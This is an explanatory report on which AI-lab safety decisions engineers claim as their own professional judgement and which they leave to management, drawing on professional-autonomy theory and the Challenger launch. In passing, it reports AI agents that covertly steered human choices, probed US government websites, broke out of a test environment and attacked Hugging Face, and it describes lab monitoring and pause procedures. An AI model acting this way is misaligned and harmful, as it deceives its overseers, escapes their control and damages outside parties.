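# Which safety decisions AI engineers claim as their own professional judgement, and which they leave to management

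## The question, the people and ten sample decisions

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Before a model reaches the public, people at these companies make many safety decisions, meaning decisions that affect how likely or severe any harm from the model would be. They choose tests for the model, judge the results, and decide whether to release it. AI engineers, the technical staff who build, test or safeguard models, make some of these decisions on their own. They advise on others, and management sometimes overrules them.

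This report asks which safety decisions AI engineers think are theirs to make when they disagree with a manager. Other branches of engineering have long argued over the same question under the name of professional autonomy, which is an employed professional's ability to act as the standards of the profession require. The answer affects how an engineer responds to being overruled. If a manager cuts a test from six weeks to two, an engineer who thinks the length of a test is management's business will see a bad decision that the manager was entitled to make. An engineer who thinks it is a professional judgement will see interference, and may complain, take the matter outside the company or leave.

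### The people

Many AI engineers have the title "researcher" or "member of technical staff". The term also includes safety researchers, who study how models go wrong and how to prevent it. The number of safety researchers is disputed. For Mint's opinion column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The first three companies said the estimate was too low. Anthropic, with 119 people in the count, replied that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function". If that is right, many people who make safety decisions don't have "safety" in their job title.

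Management means the people with authority over staff, budgets and releases, from research managers up to the chief executive. Research managers lead teams of engineers and often still do technical work. The board of directors is above management. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test a lab's models or review its safety work but are not employed by the lab.

One person can be both engineer and manager. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who approves development and release decisions in light of the company's risk assessments. Sam McCandlish held the post while chief technology officer, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. If a survey had asked either of them whether engineers or managers should judge a danger threshold, the researchers would have had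 trouble classifying the answer as an engineer's or a manager's.

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do part of the work too. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gathers the labs' own figures. By August 2026 agents led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, and agents also generate data and environments that labs use to test other models. Senior decision-makers, such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, still made the go/no-go decisions with severe or hard-to-reverse effects. An engineer may therefore lose a decision, such as which tests to run, to an agent without any dispute with a manager.

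### A model's path to release

A new model first learns from a very large body of text and other data. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training process rewards the attempts that score well. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that engineers typically test a model during training, before release and afterwards. It compares twelve companies' safety frameworks, their published policies on testing models for severe risks and deciding what to do about them. Nine of the companies set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company thinks a model could do severe harm and needs stronger protection.

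OpenAI's framework sets thresholds at two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High", for example because it could help a novice make a known biological weapon, must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if nobody plans to release it. Safeguards include filters that screen dangerous requests, limits on who may use the model, and security against theft of its weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy. Once the safeguards look adequate, the lab releases the model and keeps monitoring it for misuse and misbehaviour. By then, staff have usually been using it for some time.

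The process often returns to an earlier stage. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described how staff trying out a model trained for very long tasks saw failures that the pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

The table sets ten sample decisions along this path.

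| No. | Decision | Where it falls | What the decider has to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choosing the tests | Before and during training | Which dangers to look for, and how |
| 2 | Judging whether a danger threshold is crossed | Testing | Whether the results mean the model can do the dangerous thing |
| 3 | Judging whether safeguards suffice | Safeguards | Whether the protections would hold against a determined attacker |
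| 4 | Pausing a training run | Training | Whether a warning sign justifies stopping expensive work |
| 5 | Setting how long testing lasts | Testing | How much time the tests get before the launch date |
| 6 | Accepting residual risk and releasing | Release | Whether the risk that remains after safeguards is worth running |
| 7 | Sharing findings with an outside evaluator | Testing onwards | What someone outside the company may see |
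| 8 | Publishing a safety finding | Testing onwards | What the public may read, and when |
| 9 | Refusing a customer or use | After release | Whether to turn down business on safety grounds |
| 10 | Declining to work on a task judged unsafe | Any point | Whether an individual may say no and keep the job |

The list is illustrative. Nobody has checked whether engineers at different labs would interpret the ten items the same way, or whether the items cover all the relevant decisions. A list made for another purpose would look different. Pistillo and colleagues, who want labs to declare which decisions they will never hand to AI agents, give as examples approving a costly training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, weakening the oversight of agents, and retiring a model. Their examples overlap with decisions 4 and 6 but leave out publishing, customers and an engineer's refusal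 to do a task, since those matter little if the concern is what AI agents may authorise.

### The ten decisions at work

Decisions 1 to 3 sound purely technical, and engineers largely make them. At Anthropic, in-house experts assess the risks and draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" of whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release.

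That would matter less if the tests gave clear results, but they often do not. When Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the company's thresholds, it conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". An engineer can argue that expertise counts when results are unclear, while a manager can reply that if tests can't settle the question, the decision belongs to whoever will answer for the consequences.

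A threshold judgement can also settle a later decision. In August 2026 OpenAI determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack skills. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework had already committed the company to pausing development once a model reached that threshold. Under such a rule, whoever makes decision 2 largely determines decision 4.

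There are two kinds of pause, and the smaller stops a single run after an alarm. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a highest-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who "are expected to pause the activity" if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is rare for a lab to assign a stop decision to staff in writing, though "expected" reads more like a duty than a right. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, according to Pistillo and colleagues, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

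The large kind of pause halts a whole programme. OpenAI stopped training its latest models in late September 2026, its second halt in three months, after its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites (*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Anthropic had temporarily halted some reinforcement learning shortly before (*Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan, 2026). Stopping one run loses hours of computing time, while halting a programme can move a launch date. An engineer might well claim the first decision and leave the second to the chief executive, so a survey item that said only "pausing training" would not show which decision a respondent had in mind.

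In decision 6, release, someone explicitly weighs risk against benefit, but the written rules can be vague about who. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's rule that "a leadership team" will ask for more testing, require further safeguards or approve the model. The reviewers gave the company's framework 10% for naming people responsible for particular risks, because it named none. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) likewise found that the frameworks of five large developers sometimes lack "clear decision authority".

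Decisions 7 and 8 concern information. Anthropic has told its employees to share what they know with METR's staff, except for certain categories such as the internal designs of its models, according to *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, in Mint. Engineers there can share freely within limits that management set. At OpenAI, the limits themselves were disputed. The company fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 after investigating their contact with an outside safety researcher. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the stated reason was dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". In a statement carried by Financial Express in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about raising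 safety concerns or speaking out". On publication, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share from a pilot inside the company.

Anthropic's policy mentions customers briefly and has the Responsible Scaling Officer review major contracts for consistency with the policy. Decision 10 is the hardest to document. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation, but reporting a breach is not the same as refusing a task.

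### Claim, formal authority and influence

The question "who decides?" can refer to any of three things, and most of the confusion on this subject comes from mixing them up. A *claim* is an engineer's view that engineers should make a particular decision. *Formal authority* is the right to make a decision, which a written rule, contract or law gives to a named role. *Influence* is how much someone's view changes the outcome, whoever holds formal authority.

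Suppose a team has spent a month attacking the filter meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons. Its lead engineer thinks the filter is too weak, and thinks the people who attacked it should have the last word on whether it is good enough. That second belief is a claim. The lab's written policy gives the chief executive the last word, and so the formal authority. But the chief executive has never gone against the head of product on such a question, and the head of product wants to launch, so the lab releases the model. The influence therefore belongs to the head of product, who has no formal authority over the decision and whom the engineer would not have chosen to make it.

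People with formal authority over a decision can lose influence over it without anyone noticing. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people working with an AI agent made the final choice between options, and 86% of the time they chose the one the agent had covert instructions to favour.

Engineers can also have little influence over a decision without having claimed it as theirs to make. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and by the employees' account the company added no security measures. The report, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, also includes a spokesperson's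 reply that OpenAI takes such concerns seriously. Months after the warning, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. By their own account, the employees had a voice but very little influence. They may still not have claimed the decision as their own, since someone who warns an executive may fully accept that the executive decides and simply want a better decision.

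### What evidence exists

No published survey appears to cover which safety decisions engineers at frontier labs think should be theirs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes close in comparing AI engineers, AI researchers and safety researchers, but it covers which arguments about AI risk they found persuasive and how well they knew the safety literature. Its survey was also open to anyone with graduate coursework or a year's professional experience in machine learning, a far wider population than the staff of a few labs.

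The remaining evidence is indirect. Safety frameworks, where they are specific, are good evidence of who has formal authority, but they do not show which decisions engineers claim as their own. Open letters show what the signatories want to happen. More than 1,200 lab employees signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help prepare for a slowdown, but senior executives also signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), so it cannot show which decisions engineers claim over management.

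Press interviews raise a similar difficulty. Six people told reporters for The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) that some AI workers were urging top executives to pause development, which suggests they saw a pause as the executives' decision. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources and described employees who feared that executives would put profit before safety. Since the sources are anonymous, readers cannot tell how many were engineers.

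Resignations at least make the person's distress clear. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit publicly in September 2026, saying that the two companies cared more about beating rivals than about safety. His departure is the closest case on record to decision 10, but it is not a close match, because an engineer who leaves has not tested whether the company would have let him refuse the work and stay.

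It would also be hard to draw a fair sample for a direct survey, because a researcher would need to know who the AI engineers are. The labs declined to tell Mint's columnist even how many people they had working on safety.

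## What professional autonomy means for an employed engineer

"How much autonomy do you have?" is a poor question to ask AI engineers because they would interpret it differently. Some would take it to be about their hours and methods, others about whether their boss leaves them alone, and a few about whether they can work as their profession's standards require. A deeper problem is that, according to an old argument, anyone who takes an employer's orders has no professional autonomy. If so, no safety decision could belong to an employed engineer by professional right. The philosopher Michael Davis examined that argument in *Professional Autonomy* (1996), later a chapter of his book *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1998).

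### The case against employed professionals

In full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A true professional has the final say over his or her professional work.
2. An employee must follow the employer's orders about that work.
3. Nobody who must follow another person's orders about a piece of work has the final say over it.
4. Therefore an employed engineer is not a true professional.

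The second premise describes most jobs and the third is close to true by definition, so the argument depends almost entirely on the first. That premise appealed to engineers who compared themselves with doctors and lawyers. Frederick Haynes Newell, who had directed the US government's dam and irrigation programme until his dismissal in 1914, wrote in 1917 that a doctor or lawyer dictates to the client and "ceases to be a professional man the moment he takes orders from an employer". Most engineers of the day were employees. The historian Edwin Layton describes in *Frederick Haynes Newell and the Revolt of the Engineers* how Newell acted on this idea. Under his leadership, the American Association of Engineers grew from 2,300 members in January 1919 to 20,000 in September 1920, before internal quarrels and a better job market for young engineers reduced it to about 5,000.

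Newell wanted engineers' technical judgement protected, but he also thought engineers should plan American society and study groups of people as if they were machines. Engineers who complain about taking orders may therefore also be claiming the right to make decisions that their training does not prepare them for.

Layton's *The Revolt of the Engineers* (1971) is the best-known scholarly version of the argument. In a passage that Davis quotes, Layton wrote that "the very essence of professionalism lies in not taking orders from an employer". The book remains prominent, though according to Kline's *From Progressivism to Engineering Studies* (2008), later scholars have revised its account of how engineering became a profession.

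In *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), the sociologist Magali Sarfatti Larson argued that technical knowledge could not make up for engineers' dependence on their employers, whose interests partly determine which problems engineers work on and what counts as a solution. In her account, engineers gained autonomy mainly by leaving engineering for positions of command. In *Professions Today* (2018), Larson still describes engineers' market as subordinate to large employers. But she rejects the idea that profession and bureaucracy are opposites, since nearly all expert occupations are now practised inside organisations, and many still have, or at least claim, technical control there.

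The philosopher Kenneth Kipnis set the most demanding standard, defining professional autonomy as "control over the conditions or content of work". Davis points out that it is hard to see how any large organisation could divide up its work if every professional in it had such control.

### Davis's reply

Davis rejects the premise that professionals must have the final say, because by that standard the doctors and lawyers whom engineers envied would not be professionals either. A will is only a draft until the client signs it, and a physician who treats a competent patient against the patient's wishes commits battery. Even control over one's own time is too much to require, since an obstetrician has to attend births whenever they happen.

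Paul Camenisch proposed a weaker version, in which professionals ultimately answer only to their peers. Davis finds this no more workable. A court can rule an engineer's work negligent and impose damages heavy enough to end a career, whatever other engineers think.

After rejecting the idea that professional autonomy means having the final say, Davis first considers personal autonomy as an alternative. Philosophers developed this concept partly to explain what is wrong with brainwashing, which manipulates people's desires but leaves them free to act on them. In the accounts Davis calls agent-centred, an act is autonomous if the person doing it has certain mental capacities. Gerald Dworkin's version requires the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them in light of higher values.

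Davis has two objections to using agent-centred accounts for professional work. Under these accounts, a careless or ill-informed commitment counts as autonomous as long as the person was capable of reflecting. They also put no limit on what a person might autonomously choose, so someone with all the right capacities could autonomously promise to obey an immoral master forever. In a note to the 1996 paper, Davis suggests that these accounts have another purpose, which is to settle whose choices about their own lives others must respect. A professional's decisions, however, mostly affect other people.

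Other accounts concern the desire behind the act, and Davis illustrates them with a craving for chocolate chip cookies. On a historical account, the craving is autonomous if it came about in the right way, for example through reflection rather than hypnosis. On a structural account, it has to fit the person's other desires or life plan. Davis prefers a hypothetical account because, he argues, only it tests a desire against the world outside the person's mind. On this account, the craving is autonomous if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to all the relevant facts, including the weight gain.

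Davis then argues that membership of a profession can pass this test. He defines a profession as people in one occupation who have voluntarily organised to earn a living by serving a moral ideal, in ways that go beyond what law, market and ordinary morality require. Its standards burden each member, but a fully informed person could still choose to accept them, because the profession's reputation, and so each member's living, depends on most members keeping to them. Someone who takes the benefits and ignores the standards is cheating, like a player who breaks the rules of a game he chose to join. Anyone who can no longer accept the standards can quit, though Davis makes this sound easier than it is, since quitting also means giving up the living. Still, if he is right, a person can act autonomously in following a profession's standards, and this is what he means by professional autonomy.

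### Giving orders and overruling

Employment threatens this kind of autonomy only when an employer orders a professional to do something the profession forbids. Davis's example is a manager who wants to ship on time and tells the quality-control engineer to "work the data" until the tests come out right. The manager is substituting her judgement for the engineer's while still relying on the engineer's authority. By contrast, an order to design something that weighs under 2,000 pounds, costs under $2,000 and takes under twenty months just states a technical problem. So does an order to drop everything and fix a windscreen wiper, provided that dropping everything breaks no standard. On this view, a true professional obeys an order unless the profession's standards forbid it.

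Davis also distinguishes between ordering and overruling an engineer. Suppose an engineer reports that a model's safeguards are too weak, and the chief executive releases the model anyway. The chief executive has overruled the engineer, but the engineer keeps their professional autonomy. The engineer would lose it if the chief executive ordered them to rewrite the report so that the safeguards passed. Overruling engineers reduces their control, and probably their job satisfaction, but Davis does not count it as a loss of autonomy.

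This definition is narrow, since a lab could fully respect its engineers' professional autonomy and still ignore every warning they gave. But it gives researchers something to investigate instead of a dispute about the word "professional". Davis proposes first using the profession's standards to find out which decisions matter professionally, then separating the decisions engineers claim from those they leave to management. His questionnaire would open with the question "Which factors are your professional responsibility?" and a list including safety, health, quality, cost and beauty. Later questions would cover how often someone orders the engineer to act against those responsibilities, how often managers overrule or ignore the engineer, whether engineers can appeal, and what happens to those who do.

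Engineers do not always know their profession's standards, so their answers to a questionnaire can be wrong. Whether an engineer has professional autonomy depends on what the profession actually requires, but a questionnaire on its own can measure only whether the engineer feels autonomous, which depends on what he or she believes the profession requires. Davis interviewed engineers and managers at ten companies before he had worked out this definition, and he calls the results no more than suggestive on this point.

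### Freedom over methods, goals and conscience

Most workplace research measures freedom over how, when and where to do one's tasks. This is usually called job autonomy, and it differs from professional autonomy. An engineer who picks her own tools and works from home on Fridays has a lot of job autonomy, and she would keep it even if her manager told her to falsify a result but let her choose the method. *Professional Autonomy* also defines moral autonomy, as the ability to do what morality requires. Lying to the public about a test is wrong for anybody, so an order to lie threatens a press officer's moral autonomy as much as an engineer's. Professional autonomy covers the further duties that people take on by joining a profession.

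Some evidence suggests that workers experience these kinds of autonomy differently. Rønningstad, in *A Tale of Two Autonomies*, analysed three surveys of Norwegian welfare professionals over six years and found significant differences between their experience of professional and personal autonomy. *In Search of Autonomy* (2021), a study of a factory and a hospital unit based on 52 interviews, argues against treating autonomy as the absence of rules and proposes that workers develop it partly by learning to apply rules well. Neither study covers engineers at a technology company, but both give reason not to combine different kinds of autonomy into a single score.

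In *Autonomy in the Industrial R&D Lab* (1984), the MIT management scholar Lotte Bailyn drew the most useful distinction for people in research labs. Strategic autonomy is the freedom to set one's own research agenda, while operational autonomy is the freedom to decide how to attack a problem once someone has set it, within given limits on resources. Managers in the labs she studied assumed that scientists wanted strategic autonomy, so they gave recruits little direction, then tried to regain control by requiring approvals and sign-offs on the details. One employee had found that it was possible to do a job perfectly and still fail because it was the wrong job.

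Of 30 people Bailyn interviewed in depth at two labs, only five wanted an academic's kind of autonomy. The others preferred to be told what the company needed and to have some discretion in how they provided it. At another lab, Bailyn asked 18 professionals to place themselves on a nine-point grid, and they averaged 5.3 for strategic autonomy (over goals) and 5.9 for operational autonomy (over methods). Among the ten whose performance ratings she had, the five top performers recalled starting their careers at 3.1 on strategic and 5.8 on operational autonomy, while the five more average performers recalled starting at 5.6 on both. Bailyn concluded that new staff do best with freedom over methods first and freedom over goals later. She called her data on career stages "suggestive at best", and memories from ten people can't support a much firmer conclusion.

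Some of the ten sample decisions have both a strategic and an operational part. Choosing the tests (decision 1), for example, includes deciding which dangers to look for, which is strategic, and how to look for them, which is operational. An engineer could easily claim one part and leave the other to management.

The decision about how long testing lasts (decision 5) shows how Bailyn and Davis differ. Bailyn defines operational autonomy within the resources the organisation provides, and time is one of them. A manager who cuts a test from six weeks to two has therefore changed a limit but left the engineer free to work within it. For Davis, the engineer's autonomy depends on whether two weeks is enough to meet the profession's standards.

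### Jurisdiction

An engineer can also lose a decision to another occupation rather than to management. Sociologists use the term "jurisdiction" for an occupation's claim to control a kind of work and keep others out of it, an idea associated with Andrew Abbott's 1988 work. If biologists, security specialists and machine learning engineers each think that they should judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon, they have a dispute over jurisdiction, which could arise even in a lab where managers never interfered.

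Engineers have been bad at winning disputes over who may do engineering work. Meiksins and Smith (1993), in *Organizing Engineering Work*, compared the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and Japan, and found that engineers had not closed off their field to outsiders in any of them. They describe engineering as at best a borderline profession by this measure, because it lacks compulsory licensing and does not restrict practice to people with particular qualifications. According to Davis, American states generally exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing, on the grounds that these employers can judge credentials for themselves.

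Weak jurisdiction doesn't by itself remove professional autonomy in Davis's sense, since an unlicensed engineer can still follow the standards, but it makes refusal less effective. If the law required a licensed engineer's sign-off, a manager whose engineer refused would have to find another licensed engineer willing to sign. Without such a law, the manager can give the job to anyone else, or to an AI agent.

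### Four engineers

The definitions differ most clearly when applied to particular people. An engineer whose manager orders her to cut a safety test short has lost some job autonomy, because she no longer controls her schedule. Whether she has lost professional autonomy depends on what the standards require and on what the manager wants from her afterwards. If the shorter test still meets the standards, the order is an ordinary deadline. If it does not, and the manager wants her to certify that it does, the order is a version of "work the data". A manager who accepts her report that the test was too short to support a conclusion, and then releases the model, has overruled her without asking her to misreport the result.

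All of this assumes that some standard specifies how much testing is enough, and that it applies to her. The second assumption is doubtful for AI engineers, many of whom write software for a living. In a review of Davis's book, Byrne (2000) notes that Davis does not count software engineers as engineers, partly because their code of ethics differs too much from those of the engineering societies. If no profession's standards apply to her, Davis's test gives no answer, even if the order is reckless.

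Another engineer wants the test results shown as bar charts, but his manager insists on tables. He has perhaps lost a little job autonomy, but no professional standard is at stake unless the tables would mislead someone about a danger. He may still be just as annoyed as the engineer with the shortened test, so researchers would learn very little about professional autonomy from a survey that only counted how often managers overrule engineers.

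A third engineer chooses her own methods, hours and colleagues, but the company has set her goal of making the model refuse fewer customer requests. On Bailyn's grid, she has high operational autonomy and low strategic autonomy, which is roughly where Bailyn thought new technical staff should be. The sociologist Charles Derber is much less comfortable with this arrangement. In *Managing professionals* (1983), he argues that employers have left professionals their technical discretion but taken away their authority over projects, clients, budgets and policy. He calls the result "ideological proletarianization", meaning that these professionals have lost control over the purpose of their work, as factory workers lost control over how to do theirs.

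Davis would ask whether the standards of the engineer's profession permit the goal. Fewer refusals could mean that the model stops turning away harmless medical questions, or that it starts helping people make poisons. Davis's test seems better for safety decisions because it finds a problem only when the goal itself is dangerous, whereas Derber's complaint would apply equally to an engineer whose company told her to make the model safer.

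The last engineer agrees with every order because the company taught him his trade and trained his judgement. He would report no conflict on a questionnaire. Derber thought this was common, and found that many professionals had come to identify with management's objectives. Jeff Schmidt, a critic of how professions select their members, calls this kind of professional an "obedient thinker", whom an employer can trust to be creative within an assigned ideology.

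Suppose a company has trained an engineer to want to obey its orders. It is hard to find fault with his autonomy on an agent-centred account, because he may be perfectly capable of reflection, or on a structural account, because his wish to obey fits everything else he wants. On a historical account, it matters how he came by his views, but education shapes everyone's views, including those of people with good judgement. On Davis's test, the origin of his views doesn't matter. Whether his agreement is his own depends on whether he would still agree after seeing all the relevant facts, such as records of past failures that his training left out. If his orders break professional standards that nobody taught him, he lacks professional autonomy even though he feels he has plenty. A researcher could discover this only by comparing his answers with something outside the company.

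### Obedience to a bad standard

Comparing answers with professional standards works only if the standards are good. A profession might adopt a useless or harmful rule, perhaps because employers helped write it. If professional autonomy means being able to act as the standards require, an engineer who follows that rule seems to count as autonomous, and a manager who orders her to break it seems to violate her autonomy.

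Davis argues that a profession's standards must be morally permissible and must serve the ideal to which the profession has committed itself. A rule that fails either test is not one of the profession's standards, even if it appears in the code. So an engineer who objects that a rule does nothing for public safety is still speaking as a member of her profession. She is disputing whether acting as an engineer includes following that rule.

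This deals with rules that are corrupt or pointless, but it makes the definition harder to use. A researcher can no longer just check an order against the code, because someone first has to judge whether each rule serves its purpose, and engineers may disagree about that as much as they disagree with managers. The answer also does little about weak rules. A standard that calls for two weeks of testing where six would be sensible still counts as a standard, because it serves safety to some extent. An engineer who runs the two-week test under protest has therefore kept her professional autonomy, even though the test is too short.

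In a related objection, Byrne argues that Davis wrongly assumes that an engineer's ethical duties end with what the profession demands. Davis's separate definition of moral autonomy leaves room for other duties, but it puts them outside professional autonomy. This matters for decision 10, declining to work on a task judged unsafe. One engineer might refuse because a professional standard forbids the work, and another because she thinks it wrong for anyone to do. Only the first is claiming the decision as an engineer, but both would be counted the same way in a questionnaire that covered only whether staff should be free to refuse.

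## Telling an engineering decision from a management decision

Davis explained which orders an engineer may refuse, but a company also has to settle who makes each decision. The textbook *Engineering Ethics* (2019), by Harris, Pritchard, Rabins and colleagues, gives a test based on what the decision involves and which standards are at stake.

### The two definitions

A "proper engineering decision" is one that engineers should make, or that should at least follow professional engineering standards. It has to meet only one of two conditions:

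- It involves technical matters that require engineering expertise.
- It falls under the ethical standards in engineering codes, especially the duty to protect the public's health and safety.

A "proper management decision" is one that managers should make, or that should at least follow management considerations. It has to meet both of these conditions:

- It involves the organisation's well-being, including cost, scheduling, marketing and staff morale.
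- It does not force engineers or other professionals into unacceptable compromises with their technical or ethical standards.

The words "or at least" mean that a manager who follows engineering standards can properly make an engineering decision. This matters when studying what engineers claim, because an engineer who insists on those standards may not mind who makes the decision.

One example used to illustrate the definitions is an engineer choosing a valve for a chemical plant. The choice is clearly an engineering decision in one version, where valve B fails the minimum specifications and has already caused fatal accidents, while valve A is safer and costs 5% more, which the firm can easily afford. It belongs to management in another version, where the valves are equally safe, but B is 15% cheaper, arrives sooner and comes from a potential customer, while A's maker might become an even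 bigger customer in the long run.

In a case between these extremes, A might have a slightly better record of long-term reliability, while B is 10% cheaper and quicker to get. The authors think reasonable people could disagree about who should choose. They also warn against counting the factors on each side, since some matter more than others.

Many decisions involve both safety and money. When the two conflict substantially, engineering standards take priority, because a decision that forces an unacceptable compromise of those standards is not a proper management decision, however much money is at stake. But if engineers want much more than acceptable safety, it is not clear that their judgement should prevail. Where managers properly decide, engineers should still advise them.

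The authors deliberately leave "unacceptable" undefined, which causes trouble in a real dispute. Suppose an engineer thinks two weeks of testing is an unacceptable compromise, and her manager thinks it is merely less than ideal. They can't determine which of them should set the length of the test until they agree on whether two weeks is unacceptable, which is what they are arguing about. If the engineer decides what counts as unacceptable, she can veto anything she objects to, but the condition protects nobody if the manager decides.

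### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart during its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The company Morton Thiokol had built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints with rubber rings called O-rings. Cold made the rubber stiffer, so a ring might seal too slowly and let hot gas escape through the joint.

The evening before the launch, forecasts for launch time ranged from 26 to 29°F (about −3 to −2°C). In a teleconference with NASA, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. On that flight, in January 1985, hot gas had got past a primary ring and blackened the grease behind it.

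The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident published testimony about what followed. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineering manager, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, said they had to make a management decision. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening.

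Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, had presented the recommendation not to launch. Mason then asked him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason and two other vice-presidents held a final review, and Thiokol told NASA it now recommended launching. Boisjoly's account, *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, describes a vote by those four executives that excluded everyone else in the room.

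Mason later gave the commission two reasons for treating the launch as a management decision. The engineers were not going to be unanimous, and nobody had the data to calculate how long a cold ring would take to seal, so somebody had to use judgement. *Engineering Ethics* reconstructs this as an argument that the launch met the conditions for a management decision, because approving it could not clearly violate engineering standards if those standards gave no clear answer.

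The textbook rejects Mason's argument, though it admits the benefit of hindsight. The launch would take place more than 20°F colder than any previous launch, whereas engineers normally change conditions in small steps. The limited data pointed towards danger, and lives were at stake. There was also no evidence that refusing to launch would have threatened Thiokol's survival. The textbook concludes that this was an engineering decision, though perhaps not a clear-cut one. Mason's argument is also weak because uncertainty about a rubber seal is not a business consideration, and any judgement about it needed to come from someone who understood seals.

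The engineers disagreed about whose decision it was. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had told a colleague that afternoon that it should be an engineering decision, not one for programme management. Boisjoly opposed the launch as hard as anyone, yet he testified that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide. But he also remembered being furious when Mason first spoke of a management decision, because he knew what was coming. If asked that night, he might have given a different answer from the one he gave the commission.

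Davis's distinction between overruling engineers and ordering them to change their judgement also applies here. In his account of the Challenger launch, reprinted in *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, NASA would not launch unless the technical people approved, and Lund's approval was the last one needed. Mason overruled Boisjoly, but he wanted Lund to give an approval that carried an engineer's authority and to reach it by thinking as a manager. NASA's launch director and three other senior officials told the commission that they had not known about Thiokol's objections.

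### Engineers who had accepted the risk

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger decision and later worked for the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia. Her chapter of *NASA Cultures* describes how engineers and managers came to accept O-ring damage together. She found that the two groups were much less clearly divided than they appear in the account so far, where cautious engineers oppose managers in a hurry.

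The design did not allow for erosion of the shuttle's O-rings, but erosion appeared on the second flight. Engineers inspected the damage, calculated that the joint could survive worse, and carried on. Their decision became a precedent for the next one. Some later flights came back with little or no damage, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Then damage became so common that it looked normal. NASA was short of money and behind schedule. People on both sides followed the required procedures and took their compliance as evidence that the shuttle was safe. Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance".

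If she is right, letting engineers decide would not have been enough, because their standards had slipped along with everyone else's. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), with Boisjoly as a co-author, provide some support for this, reporting that after the January 1985 flight the engineers judged the escaping gas a tolerable risk and took no corrective action.

By that summer, the agreement was breaking down. In July, Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice-president for engineering that if a seal failure already seen in one joint happened in another, it could kill the crew. NASA reviewed the problem in August and chose to keep flying during a redesign. Vaughan's account therefore explains the earlier flights better than the evening before the launch, when engineers objected and executives reversed their recommendation. Her account is still a serious problem for the textbook's test, which depends on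 engineering standards staying fixed while managers push against them.

### A badly presented case

Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, puts more of the blame on the engineers. His book *Visual Explanations* argues that they had the right theory but presented it so badly that they failed to stop the launch. None of their 13 charts plotted O-ring damage against temperature for every flight. The charts gave temperatures for only two previous flights. Gas had leaked past a ring on both, but one had launched in warm weather, so anyone in favour of launching could use it as a counterexample. Tufte thought a single graph of all the flights would have prevented the launch.

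Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn the graph, because Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures and other data in September 1985 and received nothing. They also argue that Tufte plotted the wrong things. His graph combined several kinds of damage into one score, when the engineers were worried about gas getting past a ring that had not sealed. It also mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures.

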